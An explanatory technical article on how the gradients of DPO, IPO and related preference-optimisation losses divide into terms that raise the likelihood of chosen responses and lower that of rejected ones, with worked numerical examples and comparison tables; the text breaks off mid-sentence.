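# How the gradients of DPO, IPO and related preference losses split into raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones

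## What do preference losses train on, and what does raising or lowering a likelihood mean?

Preference losses train a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, the training data contain two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The best known preference loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many variants followed, including identity preference optimization (IPO). According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of leading models still use these losses extensively because they are simple, even though reinforcement learning tends to score slightly better.

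A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Its gradient is the direction, in the space of the model's parameters, along which the loss grows fastest, and training steps the opposite way. For DPO and related losses, that step is a weighted sum of two terms, one that acts to raise the likelihood of the preferred response and one that acts to lower the likelihood of the rejected response. In practice, the likelihoods often don't change this way. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive down the probabilities of both responses. Explaining this requires being precise about what it means to raise or lower a likelihood.

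### The likelihood of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a given stretch of text the model computes one real number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A bigger logit means a bigger share. Since the shares have to add up to one, only the differences between logits matter.

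The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. During training the model does not write anything. It reads a finished response from the dataset, and at each position its output gives the probability of the token that actually comes next (practitioners call this teacher forcing). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood of the response:

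log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Small changes in token probabilities can add up to a large change in a response's likelihood, because its log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7. Its log-likelihood is 200 × log 0.7, or about −71 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10^−31. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. If the log-likelihood falls from −71 to −81, the response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, even though each token's probability only has to fall from 0.70 to about 0.67.

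Supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before preference training, uses nothing but this quantity. Its loss on a response is

L_SFT = −log π(y|x)

so making the loss smaller makes the response likelier. As Lambert notes, this is the loss of pretraining applied to different data, with the prompt's tokens masked out so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users ask. Preference training masks the prompt in the same way.

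The gradient of a response's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters θ is the score vector of that response:

s = ∇_θ log π(y|x)

A response's score vector s is the gradient of its log-likelihood, with one entry per parameter, so billions in a large model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write s_w for the score vector of the preferred response and s_l for that of the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser). Adding a small multiple ηs to the parameters raises the response's log-likelihood by about η‖s‖², the step size times the squared length of the score vector. Subtracting ηs lowers it by about as much. A step of plain gradient descent on the supervised loss adds exactly ηs. Raising a likelihood therefore means adding a small multiple of the response's score vector to the parameters, and lowering it means subtracting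 one. The same parameters also produce the probabilities of every other response, so these steps can change those probabilities too.

### What one token's gradient looks like

A response's score vector is built out of contributions from single positions, and each contribution starts with a short calculation about the softmax. At one position, the log-probability of the target token y is

log p(y) = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

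Differentiate with respect to the logits. The first term contributes a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. The second contributes, for each token, minus its current probability. With e_y for the vector that has a one at the target and zeros elsewhere, the result is

∇_z log p(y) = e_y − p

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the same derivation line by line. Many papers write the expression with its sign reversed, p − e_y, because they differentiate the loss −log p(y). In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) interprets that difference as a force pulling the current prediction towards the target.

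Here is the gradient for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, first with the most likely token, A, as the target and then with the least likely, D.

| Token | Current probability | Gradient of log p(A) | Gradient of log p(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.98 |

Each gradient column sums to zero. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) proves that this holds in general, since the entry at the target exactly balances the sum of the others. A step along the gradient therefore raises the target's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. A step against the gradient lowers the target's logit and raises the others in the same proportions.

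Supervised fine-tuning therefore already lowers the probability of alternatives. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that the cross-entropy loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses, suppresses competing tokens only because the probabilities must sum to one. Preference losses, by contrast, target a particular response to push down.

The rule about "all the rest" applies to logits and does not always hold for probabilities. If training pushes D down by half of the last column, the logits of A, B and C all rise. But A's logit rises most, so after the softmax A's probability goes from 0.70 to 0.76, while B's drops from 0.20 to 0.17 and C's from 0.08 to 0.06. This behaviour determines where the removed probability goes, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace several odd side effects of DPO to it.

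The size of the gradient depends on the probability the model already assigns to the target token. The target's own entry is 1 − p(y), so for a token with probability 0.99 the entry is 0.01, and another step to raise its likelihood has almost no effect. For a token with probability 0.02, the entry is 0.98. The other entries scale in the same way, and as *GAW-PO* (2026) points out, the absolute values of the whole vector add up to 2(1 − p(y)). In a response where most tokens are near-certain, a few low-probability tokens therefore supply most of the gradient.

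(Strictly, that is a statement about logits too. To reach the parameters, the vector e_y − p at each position passes back through the network, which multiplies it by the derivatives of that position's logits with respect to θ. The score vector is the sum of the results over all positions. Two tokens with equally large logit gradients can still move the parameters by different amounts.)

Raising and lowering a token's probability therefore differ in more than sign. As p(y) rises toward one, the target's entry in the score vector shrinks toward zero, and log p(y) cannot exceed zero. As p(y) falls, that entry grows, from 0.5 at p(y) = 0.5 to 0.99 at p(y) = 0.01, and log p(y) has no lower bound. A loss that simply subtracted the score vectors of unwanted responses would have no natural stopping point, so something else in the loss has to limit the decrease.

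### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference loss trains on triplets of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, a fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. One dataset they used, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, has 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. For a controlled test on film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier instead of people to label the preferences.

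Most popular datasets now use a strong language model as the judge, though some involve hardly any judging. Lambert reports that for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The model being trained then wrote neither response, and both may be rather unlikely under it. This matters because 1 − p(y) is larger for less likely responses.

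A preference label also shows only which of two responses was judged better, so the rejected response may be decent and the chosen one may be poor.

To turn comparisons into a loss, DPO borrows a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a hidden score, here a reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

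P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability. This model is a convenient approximation of how people choose, and some later losses drop it.

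### The DPO loss and its margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then trains the language model to maximise that reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the divergence from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the language model that is usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known exact solution of this maximisation problem, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. They solved that expression for r, which yields β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the prompt's term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

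L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the trained model gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less.

Training normally starts from the reference model, so every implicit reward begins at zero. When no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first make one by supervised training on only the chosen responses. This raises the likelihood of the chosen responses before DPO begins.

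Everything inside the σ except β is a single number, the margin:

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

h measures how far, in nats, training has moved the log-likelihood of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one since the reference model. The loss on a pair is −log σ(βh). Chen and colleagues write h as m with a tilde, and the original DPO code stores it in a variable called "logits", which is different from the token logits above.

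At the start of training, h = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 nats lowers the loss to 0.31, and a margin of 30 lowers it to 0.05. With β = 1, a margin of 10 nats puts σ(βh) above 0.9999, and the pair contributes almost nothing more to training. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference, because a smaller margin is enough to bring the loss near zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiment.

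The loss depends on the two responses only through h, and many different changes in their likelihoods give the same h. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −80 and the rejected one −90. In one training run, the chosen response rises to −76 and the rejected one falls to −96. In another, the chosen response falls to −85 and the rejected one to −105. In both runs h is 10 nats, so with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.31. But the first model has become about 55 times more likely to give the chosen response, while the second has become about 150 times less likely to give it.

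## How does the DPO gradient split into two weighted terms?

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the two responses only through the margin h, so by the chain rule its gradient is a single number times the gradient of h. Since h is a difference of log-likelihoods, its gradient is a difference of two score vectors, one for each response. Multiplying this difference by the number gives the two weighted terms.

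### From the loss to the gradient

Take one pair and write u = βh for the argument of the sigmoid. The loss is

L = −log σ(u)

The slope of the logistic function at u is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Differentiating the logarithm divides this by σ(u), which leaves 1 − σ(u), and that equals σ(−u):

dL/du = −σ′(u)/σ(u) = −(1 − σ(u)) = −σ(−u)

Next comes the gradient of u with respect to the parameters. Written out, the margin is

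h = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The reference model does not change during training, so the bracket is a constant and its gradient is zero. The other two log-likelihoods contribute their score vectors:

∇_θ u = β ∇_θ h = β(s_w − s_l)

Multiplying the two results gives the gradient of the loss on the pair:

∇_θ L = −βσ(−βh)(s_w − s_l)

Gradient descent subtracts η times this from the parameters, so the step is

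Δθ = η · βσ(−βh) · s_w − η · βσ(−βh) · s_l

The part with s_w is the push-up term. It adds a multiple of the chosen response's score vector, which acts to raise that response's likelihood. The part with s_l is the push-down term, which subtracts a multiple of the rejected response's score vector. Both terms are multiplied by βσ(−βh), the pair weight. The loss over a dataset is an average over pairs, so its gradient is the average of these expressions, each with its own weight.

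The reference model now appears only in h, so for a given model and pair it affects the size of the step but not its direction.

A small step of this kind raises the pair's own margin by about η times the weight times ‖s_w − s_l‖², which is positive unless the two score vectors are equal. The step does not guarantee that the chosen response's likelihood rises or that the rejected response's likelihood falls. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the chosen response can lose likelihood when the two score vectors have a large inner product.

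*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) uses a simplified model to make the difference s_w − s_l easy to interpret. In this model, a response's log-ratio to the reference is a weighted sum of its features, minus a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. The normalising term cancels between the two responses, so the step moves the feature weights along the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. For example, if the features are politeness and brevity, and the responses are equally polite but the chosen one is shorter, the step changes only the weight on brevity.

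### What makes the weight large

Rafailov and colleagues label the sigmoid in their gradient "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". Since βh is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, σ(−βh) is above one half exactly when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it grows with the size of the error. (They keep β outside the weight, as does Lambert, who describes a weight running from 0 to 1. Here the pair weight includes β.)

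In this reading, "wrong" refers only to the implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. Suppose the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −40 under the reference model and the rejected one has −38, so the rejected response is about seven times likelier. At the start of training, h is still 0, so the pair gets the same weight as every other pair. If the log-likelihoods then move to −39.5 and −38.5, h is 1 and the pair counts as correctly ordered, although the rejected response is still more likely under the trained model.

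Every margin starts at zero, and a small step on a pair raises that pair's margin. A pair therefore becomes misordered, with a negative margin, mostly through steps on other pairs that push the model the other way. This can happen to a hard but correctly labelled pair or to a mislabelled one, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO is especially sensitive to mislabelled pairs for this reason. With β = 0.1, a mislabelled pair at h = −10 has 2.7 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at h = 10. The formula has no term that distinguishes a useful correction from a labelling error.

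One circulating version of the DPO paper has a sign error in its appendix. The last line of the gradient derivation there gives the sigmoid's argument as chosen reward minus rejected reward, which would put more weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The main text has the correct order, rejected minus chosen, as derived above.

The appendix's error comes from starting with a loss that has the two responses swapped. Differentiating that loss correctly would give the sigmoid that the appendix prints, but it would also reverse the bracket to s_l − s_w, so training would favour the rejected response. The printed line combines the sigmoid from the swapped loss with the bracket from the correct one. Lambert derives the gradient from the correct loss and gets the main text's sign, as do Houliston and colleagues.

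A numerical check also confirms the main text's formula. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.3133 at h = 10 to 0.2873 at h = 11, a drop of 0.026. The main text's formula gives a slope of 0.027 at h = 10 and 0.025 at h = 11, while the appendix's formula gives 0.073 at h = 10.

### How the weight behaves in numbers

In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected responses have reference log-likelihoods of −40 and −38, and β = 0.1. At the start of training, h = 0, so the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the chosen response's log-likelihood later falls by 2 nats to −42 and the rejected one's falls by 12 nats to −50, then h = −2 − (−12) = 10. The loss is then 0.313 and the weight is 0.027.

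Yet the model is now about 7 times less likely to give the chosen response than it was at the start. The weight has also dropped by almost half, so the term that raises the chosen response's probability is weaker even though that probability has fallen.

The same calculation for other margins gives:

| Margin h (nats) | Loss | Pair weight | Weight relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 3.049 | 0.095 | 1.91 |
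| −10 | 1.313 | 0.073 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 | 0.54 |
| 29.4 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and β. Because the weight starts at β/2, it can't more than double, however badly the model misorders the pair, but it can shrink almost to zero. Its larger effect is therefore to nearly eliminate the gradient from pairs the model has already separated, although the usual description stresses the extra weight on errors.

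The weight falls slowly as the margin h grows. It reaches a tenth of its starting value when σ(−βh) = 0.05, or βh = log 19 ≈ 2.94. With β = 0.1, that is a margin of 29.4 nats, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have to grow about six-trillion-fold relative to the reference model. Long responses can reach this margin through small changes to each token. If the whole margin comes from a rejected response of 200 tokens, each token has to lose about 0.15 nats on average, for instance by falling from a probability of 0.70 to 0.60. In a response of ten tokens, each would have to lose almost 3 nats. Short responses therefore tend to keep a substantial weight for longer.

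A larger β makes this curve taller and narrower. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. With β = 0.5, the weight starts at 0.25, five times its starting value with β = 0.1, and falls to a tenth of that at a margin of only 5.9 nats. Beyond a margin of about 5 nats, the larger β gives the smaller weight. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same two effects for a related loss that divides each log-likelihood by the response's length. It finds that raising β strengthens the updates on misordered pairs and makes the updates on well-separated pairs fade faster.

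The overall size of the weights may matter less than it seems to. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This largely cancels any factor common to all pairs, such as the β/2 at the start of training, so the step depends mainly on the pairs' relative weights.

The weight also limits the push-down term, which has no limit on its own. Houliston and colleagues illustrate the need for a limit by writing the score vector as ∇π/π, where a small π in the denominator seems to strengthen the update, although a token's own entry in the logit gradient, 1 − p, never exceeds 1. In DPO, the pair weight eventually shrinks the push-down term, but only if the margin grows. Suppose the log-probabilities of both responses in the example fall by 20 nats, to −60 and −58. Then h is still 0, so both terms keep their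 first-step weight of 0.05.

### A supervised loss with a moving weight

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response takes the step ηs_w. The push-up term of DPO is that same step multiplied by the pair weight, and the push-down term is a supervised step on the rejected response with the same multiplier and the sign reversed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, turn this into a loss of its own:

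L̂ = −w̄ log π(y_w|x) + w̄ log π(y_l|x)

Here w̄ is the current value of βσ(−βh), recomputed at every step but held constant during differentiation. Deep learning libraries have an operation for this, usually called "detach". The gradient of L̂ is −w̄(s_w − s_l), which is the DPO gradient.

L̂ has the same gradient as the DPO loss but not the same value. In the worked example, L̂ is 0.10 at the start and −0.22 at the later point, while the DPO loss is 0.693 and 0.313. Wang and colleagues note that the equivalent form of NPO, a loss that uses only unwanted responses, also matches the original loss in gradient but not necessarily in value. A training curve of L̂ would be hard to interpret because its value depends on a weight that keeps changing.

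Holding the weight constant is essential. If the program also differentiated the weight, the product rule would add a second contribution, and the multiplier of s_w − s_l in the step would become

βσ(−βh) − β²σ(βh)σ(−βh) · [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]

At the later point in the example, the bracketed term is 8 nats, and the multiplier drops from 0.027 to 0.011. For a pair with the same margin and a bracketed term above about 14 nats, the multiplier would turn negative, and training would lower the likelihood of the chosen response and raise that of the rejected one. Gaps of that size are common because a long response usually has a much lower log-likelihood than a short one.

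With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, the first DPO step on a pair is the sum of a supervised step on the chosen response and a reversed step on the rejected response, each at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Ren describes DPO on a fixed dataset as analogous to supervised fine-tuning, with an effective learning rate that applies to a whole response, adapts during training and can be negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning, distinguishing supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning methods by the source of the responses, the source of the reward and the coefficient that multiplies each gradient.

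DPO is a supervised loss in that it trains on fixed responses, with the same score vectors as supervised fine-tuning, but it weights them differently. Ordinary weighted training gives each example its own weight, often set in advance, whereas the weight of a chosen response in DPO depends on the current model and on the rejected response it is paired with. If the same chosen response were paired with a different rejected one, it would have a different weight after the first few steps.

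On the very first step, every pair has the weight β/2, and DPO takes the same step as a loss with that weight fixed for good. The two diverge only as the margins spread out. (Rafailov and colleagues report that without the weight a model can degenerate into meaningless text, evidence that a later section examines.)

### Which tokens remain in the difference

Each score vector is a sum over tokens, so the difference between them is

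s_w − s_l = Σ_t ∇_θ log π(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − Σ_t ∇_θ log π(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t)

where y_w,t is token t of the chosen response and y_w,<t stands for the tokens before it. The pair weight multiplies every token in both sums alike. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this DPO's "isotropic scaling assumption": tokens may have very different gradients, but the loss gives none of them a multiplier of its own.

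Some tokens nevertheless drop out. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney." Treat each word and the full stop as one token. Both sums contain the gradient for "The" after the prompt, for "capital" after "The", and for "is" after "The capital". Token, context and parameters are all the same, so the gradients are identical and the subtraction removes them exactly. (With dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, the two copies could differ slightly.)

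At the fourth position the tokens differ but the context is still the same, so the model has a single probability vector p for both. The gradient with respect to the logits is e_w − p for "Canberra" and e_l − p for "Sydney". In the difference p cancels:

(e_w − p) − (e_l − p) = e_w − e_l

The result is +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. The token probabilities affect the gradient at this position only through the pair weight.

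The next token, the full stop, is the same in both responses, but it follows "Canberra" in one and "Sydney" in the other. The model may give it a probability of 0.95 after "Canberra" and 0.90 after "Sydney", and the network's internal state also differs. The two gradients partly oppose each other but generally don't cancel completely, so even identical text contributes to the gradient when it comes after the first difference.

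How much text cancels therefore depends on where the responses first differ, not just on how much they share. If two 200-token answers differ only in the last word, almost all their tokens drop out of the gradient, whereas every token remains if they differ only in the first word.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, examine the consequences for models that extract information from text as JSON, a format of nested fields, brackets and quotation marks. Their rejected outputs are often copies of the correct record with a single label or link changed. Brackets and field names far outnumber the tokens that decide whether a record is correct, but every token carries the same pair weight. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution.

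DPO gives no direct gradient to the opening that the chosen and rejected responses share before the change. The opening's log-ratios appear in both halves of h and cancel, so the opening could become much more or less likely without changing the loss. If the model is uncertain about a correct label in the opening, DPO does not directly raise that label's probability. The opening's probabilities can still drift in practice, because the updates for later tokens change parameters that also determine them.

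To address this, Fodeh and colleagues add a supervised term that acts on chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold. When they lowered the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, so the term covered far fewer tokens, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) fell by 18.3 points on one extraction task and by 4.3 on another. This suggests that DPO's own gradient does too little to raise the probability of uncertain chosen tokens in such data. But the added term covers uncertain tokens both before and after the point where the two responses first differ, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gradient cancelling in their shared opening.

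## What weights do IPO and other preference losses use?

DPO multiplies both terms of its step by the same pair weight, a sigmoid of the margin. Other preference losses replace that sigmoid with another function or multiply the two terms by different numbers, but most keep the same two score vectors.

### Two multipliers for any pair of likelihoods

Take any loss on a pair that depends on the model only through log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). It may combine the two in any differentiable way, and it may contain constants such as the reference model's log-likelihoods. By the chain rule, a gradient descent step on this loss is

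Δθ = η(d_w s_w − d_l s_l)

where

d_w = −∂L/∂log π(y_w|x) and d_l = ∂L/∂log π(y_l|x)

Chen and colleagues call d_w and d_l the incentive coefficients. With these signs, a positive d_w acts to raise the chosen response's likelihood and a positive d_l acts to lower the rejected one's. For a given model and pair, the score vectors are the same under every such loss, so the choice of loss affects a single step only through two numbers. (Over many steps, different losses produce different models, and the score vectors then differ too.)

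The condition on the loss excludes some methods. Token-level DPO (TDPO) also includes a divergence between the reference model's and the trained model's next-token distributions along the rejected response, and the gradient of that divergence adds an extra vector to s_l. TI-DPO multiplies each token's log-probability by an importance weight, which turns the score vectors into weighted sums. For both methods, Chen and colleagues keep a DPO-style sigmoid as the coefficient and account for the change in the vectors.

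The table below lists the coefficients for seven losses. Besides the margin h, it uses these symbols:

- m is the raw gap log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), without a reference model.
- Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the reference model, so h = Δ_w − Δ_l.
- n_w and n_l are the lengths of the responses in tokens.
- m_n is the length-normalised gap β log π(y_w|x)/n_w − β log π(y_l|x)/n_l.
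- σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is the slope of the logistic function, which peaks at 1/4 when u = 0.

| Loss | d_w (chosen) | d_l (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βh) | βσ(−βh) |
| IPO | 2(1/(2τ) − h) | 2(1/(2τ) − h) |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ while m < γ, then λ | 1 while m < γ, then 0 |
| SimPO | (β/n_w) σ(γ − m_n) | (β/n_l) σ(γ − m_n) |
| CPO | βσ(−βm) + λ | βσ(−βm) |
| KTO | λ_D β σ′(β(Δ_w − z_0)) | λ_U β σ′(β(Δ_l − z_0)) |
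| DIL-BCE | σ(−Δ_w) | σ(Δ_l) |

The remaining letters are constants that the developer sets, except for KTO's reference point z_0, which changes during training. The rows for SimPO (simple preference optimization), CPO (contrastive preference optimization) and DIL-BCE (a binary cross-entropy loss derived from imitation learning) follow Chen and colleagues. The KTO row follows the original loss in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which differs in important ways from Chen and colleagues' version.

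### IPO: a weight that changes sign

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) proposed IPO to fix a weakness in DPO. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, and the penalty for leaving the reference model loses its effect. Real preferences are rarely this one-sided, but small datasets make them look that way. If 80% of people would prefer one response and the dataset has only one label for the pair, the observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%.

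This happens because DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO uses the untransformed probability, hence the "identity" in its name. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the reward replaced by the probability that a response beats another drawn from the reference model. Since that reward stays between 0 and 1, the penalty remains effective.

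Under the best model for this objective, the margin between any two responses equals the difference between their average win rates, divided by the penalty strength τ. The dataset contains single labels and no win rates, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each pair twice. With the winner first, the target for the margin is 1/τ, and with the loser first it is 0. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² is, up to a constant,

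L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

This is the form in the 2023 preprint of the paper, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023). The gradient of h is s_w − s_l, as in DPO, so the step is

Δθ = η · 2(1/(2τ) − h)(s_w − s_l)

The weight is a straight line in h. It is positive below the target 1/(2τ), zero at the target and negative above it. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. Here are the weights at four margins, with those of DPO at β = 0.1 for comparison:

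| Margin h (nats) | IPO weight | Relative to start | DPO weight | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.073 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.76 |
| 8 | −6 | −0.6 | 0.031 | 0.62 |

At a margin of 8 nats, the IPO step subtracts a multiple of the chosen response's score vector and adds a multiple of the rejected one's. It therefore acts to make the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely, which pulls the margin back towards 5 nats. The DPO step never reverses in this way, because its weight approaches zero as the margin grows but never becomes negative.

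Negative weights can persist at the optimum, not just briefly after a step that overshoots. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested a toy model that chooses among three responses, A, B and C, by training it on three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. With τ = 0.1, the target for each margin is 5, but the A–C margin must equal the sum of the other two, so all three can't reach the target. The loss is smallest when the A–B and B–C margins are 3.33 and the A–C margin is 6.67. The weights are then 3.33, 3.33 and −3.33, and the three steps cancel exactly. In a language model, pairs interact through shared parameters, so training could similarly settle with some pairs beyond the target and others short of it.

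For a uniform reference model, this optimum gives A a probability of about 0.96 with τ = 0.1 and 0.45 with τ = 1. DPO drove the probability of A to 1 at every penalty strength the researchers tried. They ran these comparisons only on toy problems with three or four responses, and left tests on language models to future work.

The IPO weight also has no upper limit on badly misordered pairs. At h = −30 it is seven times its starting value, whereas the DPO weight can at most double. If a pair is mislabelled and the rest of the data makes its h negative, its weight relative to a pair at h = 0 can therefore be larger under IPO than under DPO.

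IPO uses the same target for every pair, however much better the chosen response is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) concludes that IPO strengthens the training signal on pairs of similar quality and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. The target also doesn't depend on length, so long responses reach it with smaller changes per token than short ones, just as they reach a given margin in DPO.

### Why the sizes of weights are not comparable

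At the start of training, the IPO weight in the table is 10 and the DPO weight is 0.05, but IPO does not necessarily train 200 times harder, because its weights depend on how the loss is scaled. The table's IPO weights at 0, 5 and 8 nats are 10, 0 and −6. The published version of the IPO paper multiplies the loss by τ, which changes them to 1, 0 and −0.6. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, writes the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which gives 0.1, 0 and −0.06 when β = 0.1. All three versions have the same minimum.

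With plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. A fixed cap on the length of the gradient, which many training runs use, breaks this equivalence because a larger constant makes the gradient reach the cap more often. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop largely cancel the constant, just as they cancel the shared β/2 at the start of DPO. Learning rates also differ between losses in practice, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO.

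Rescaling a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of its weights, the margin at which they reach zero, the proportion by which they change from one margin to another, or the ratio d_w/d_l, so these properties can be compared across losses. But the same hyperparameter value can mean different things in different versions of a loss. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats in the survey's version of IPO and 10 nats in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which writes the loss as (βh − 1)².

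### The weight as the slope of a curve

DPO and IPO are both functions of the margin alone. Tang and colleagues treat such losses as one family,

L = f(βh)

where f is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases from left to right. The chain rule gives both incentive coefficients at once:

d_w = d_l = −β f′(βh)

The pair weight is therefore minus the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, derives the same coefficient and recovers DPO's weight from the logistic loss.

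Tang and colleagues took their candidates for f from statistics, where researchers have long used such functions to train classifiers. A preference loss also trains a classifier, in this case to predict which of two responses was preferred. The table gives each candidate's weight, with u = βh, and the size of that weight relative to its value at the start of training when β = 0.1.

| Loss | f(u) | Pair weight | h = −30 | h = 15 | h = 30 |
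|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−u)) | βσ(−u) | 1.91 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2β(1 − u) | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | β while u < 1, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | 2β(1 − u) while u < 1, then 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | β exp(−u) | 20.1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(u))² | 2βσ(u)σ(−u)² | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

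Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, which makes the weight positive at the start of training. Because f is convex, the weight never grows as the margin grows. For pairs with a large positive margin, the weight approaches zero under the logistic and exponential losses, is zero under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, and is negative under the squared loss.

The Savage loss is an exception. It is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses, and its weight peaks at u ≈ −0.69 and shrinks on either side. It gives a badly misordered pair (u ≈ −3) a third of the starting weight, whereas the exponential loss gives it twenty times the starting weight. The small weight helps if the misordered pairs are mostly labelling errors, but it slows learning on them if they are mostly difficult and correctly labelled.

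Early in training, the smooth losses are more alike than the table suggests. For small margins, the weight is approximately a straight line,

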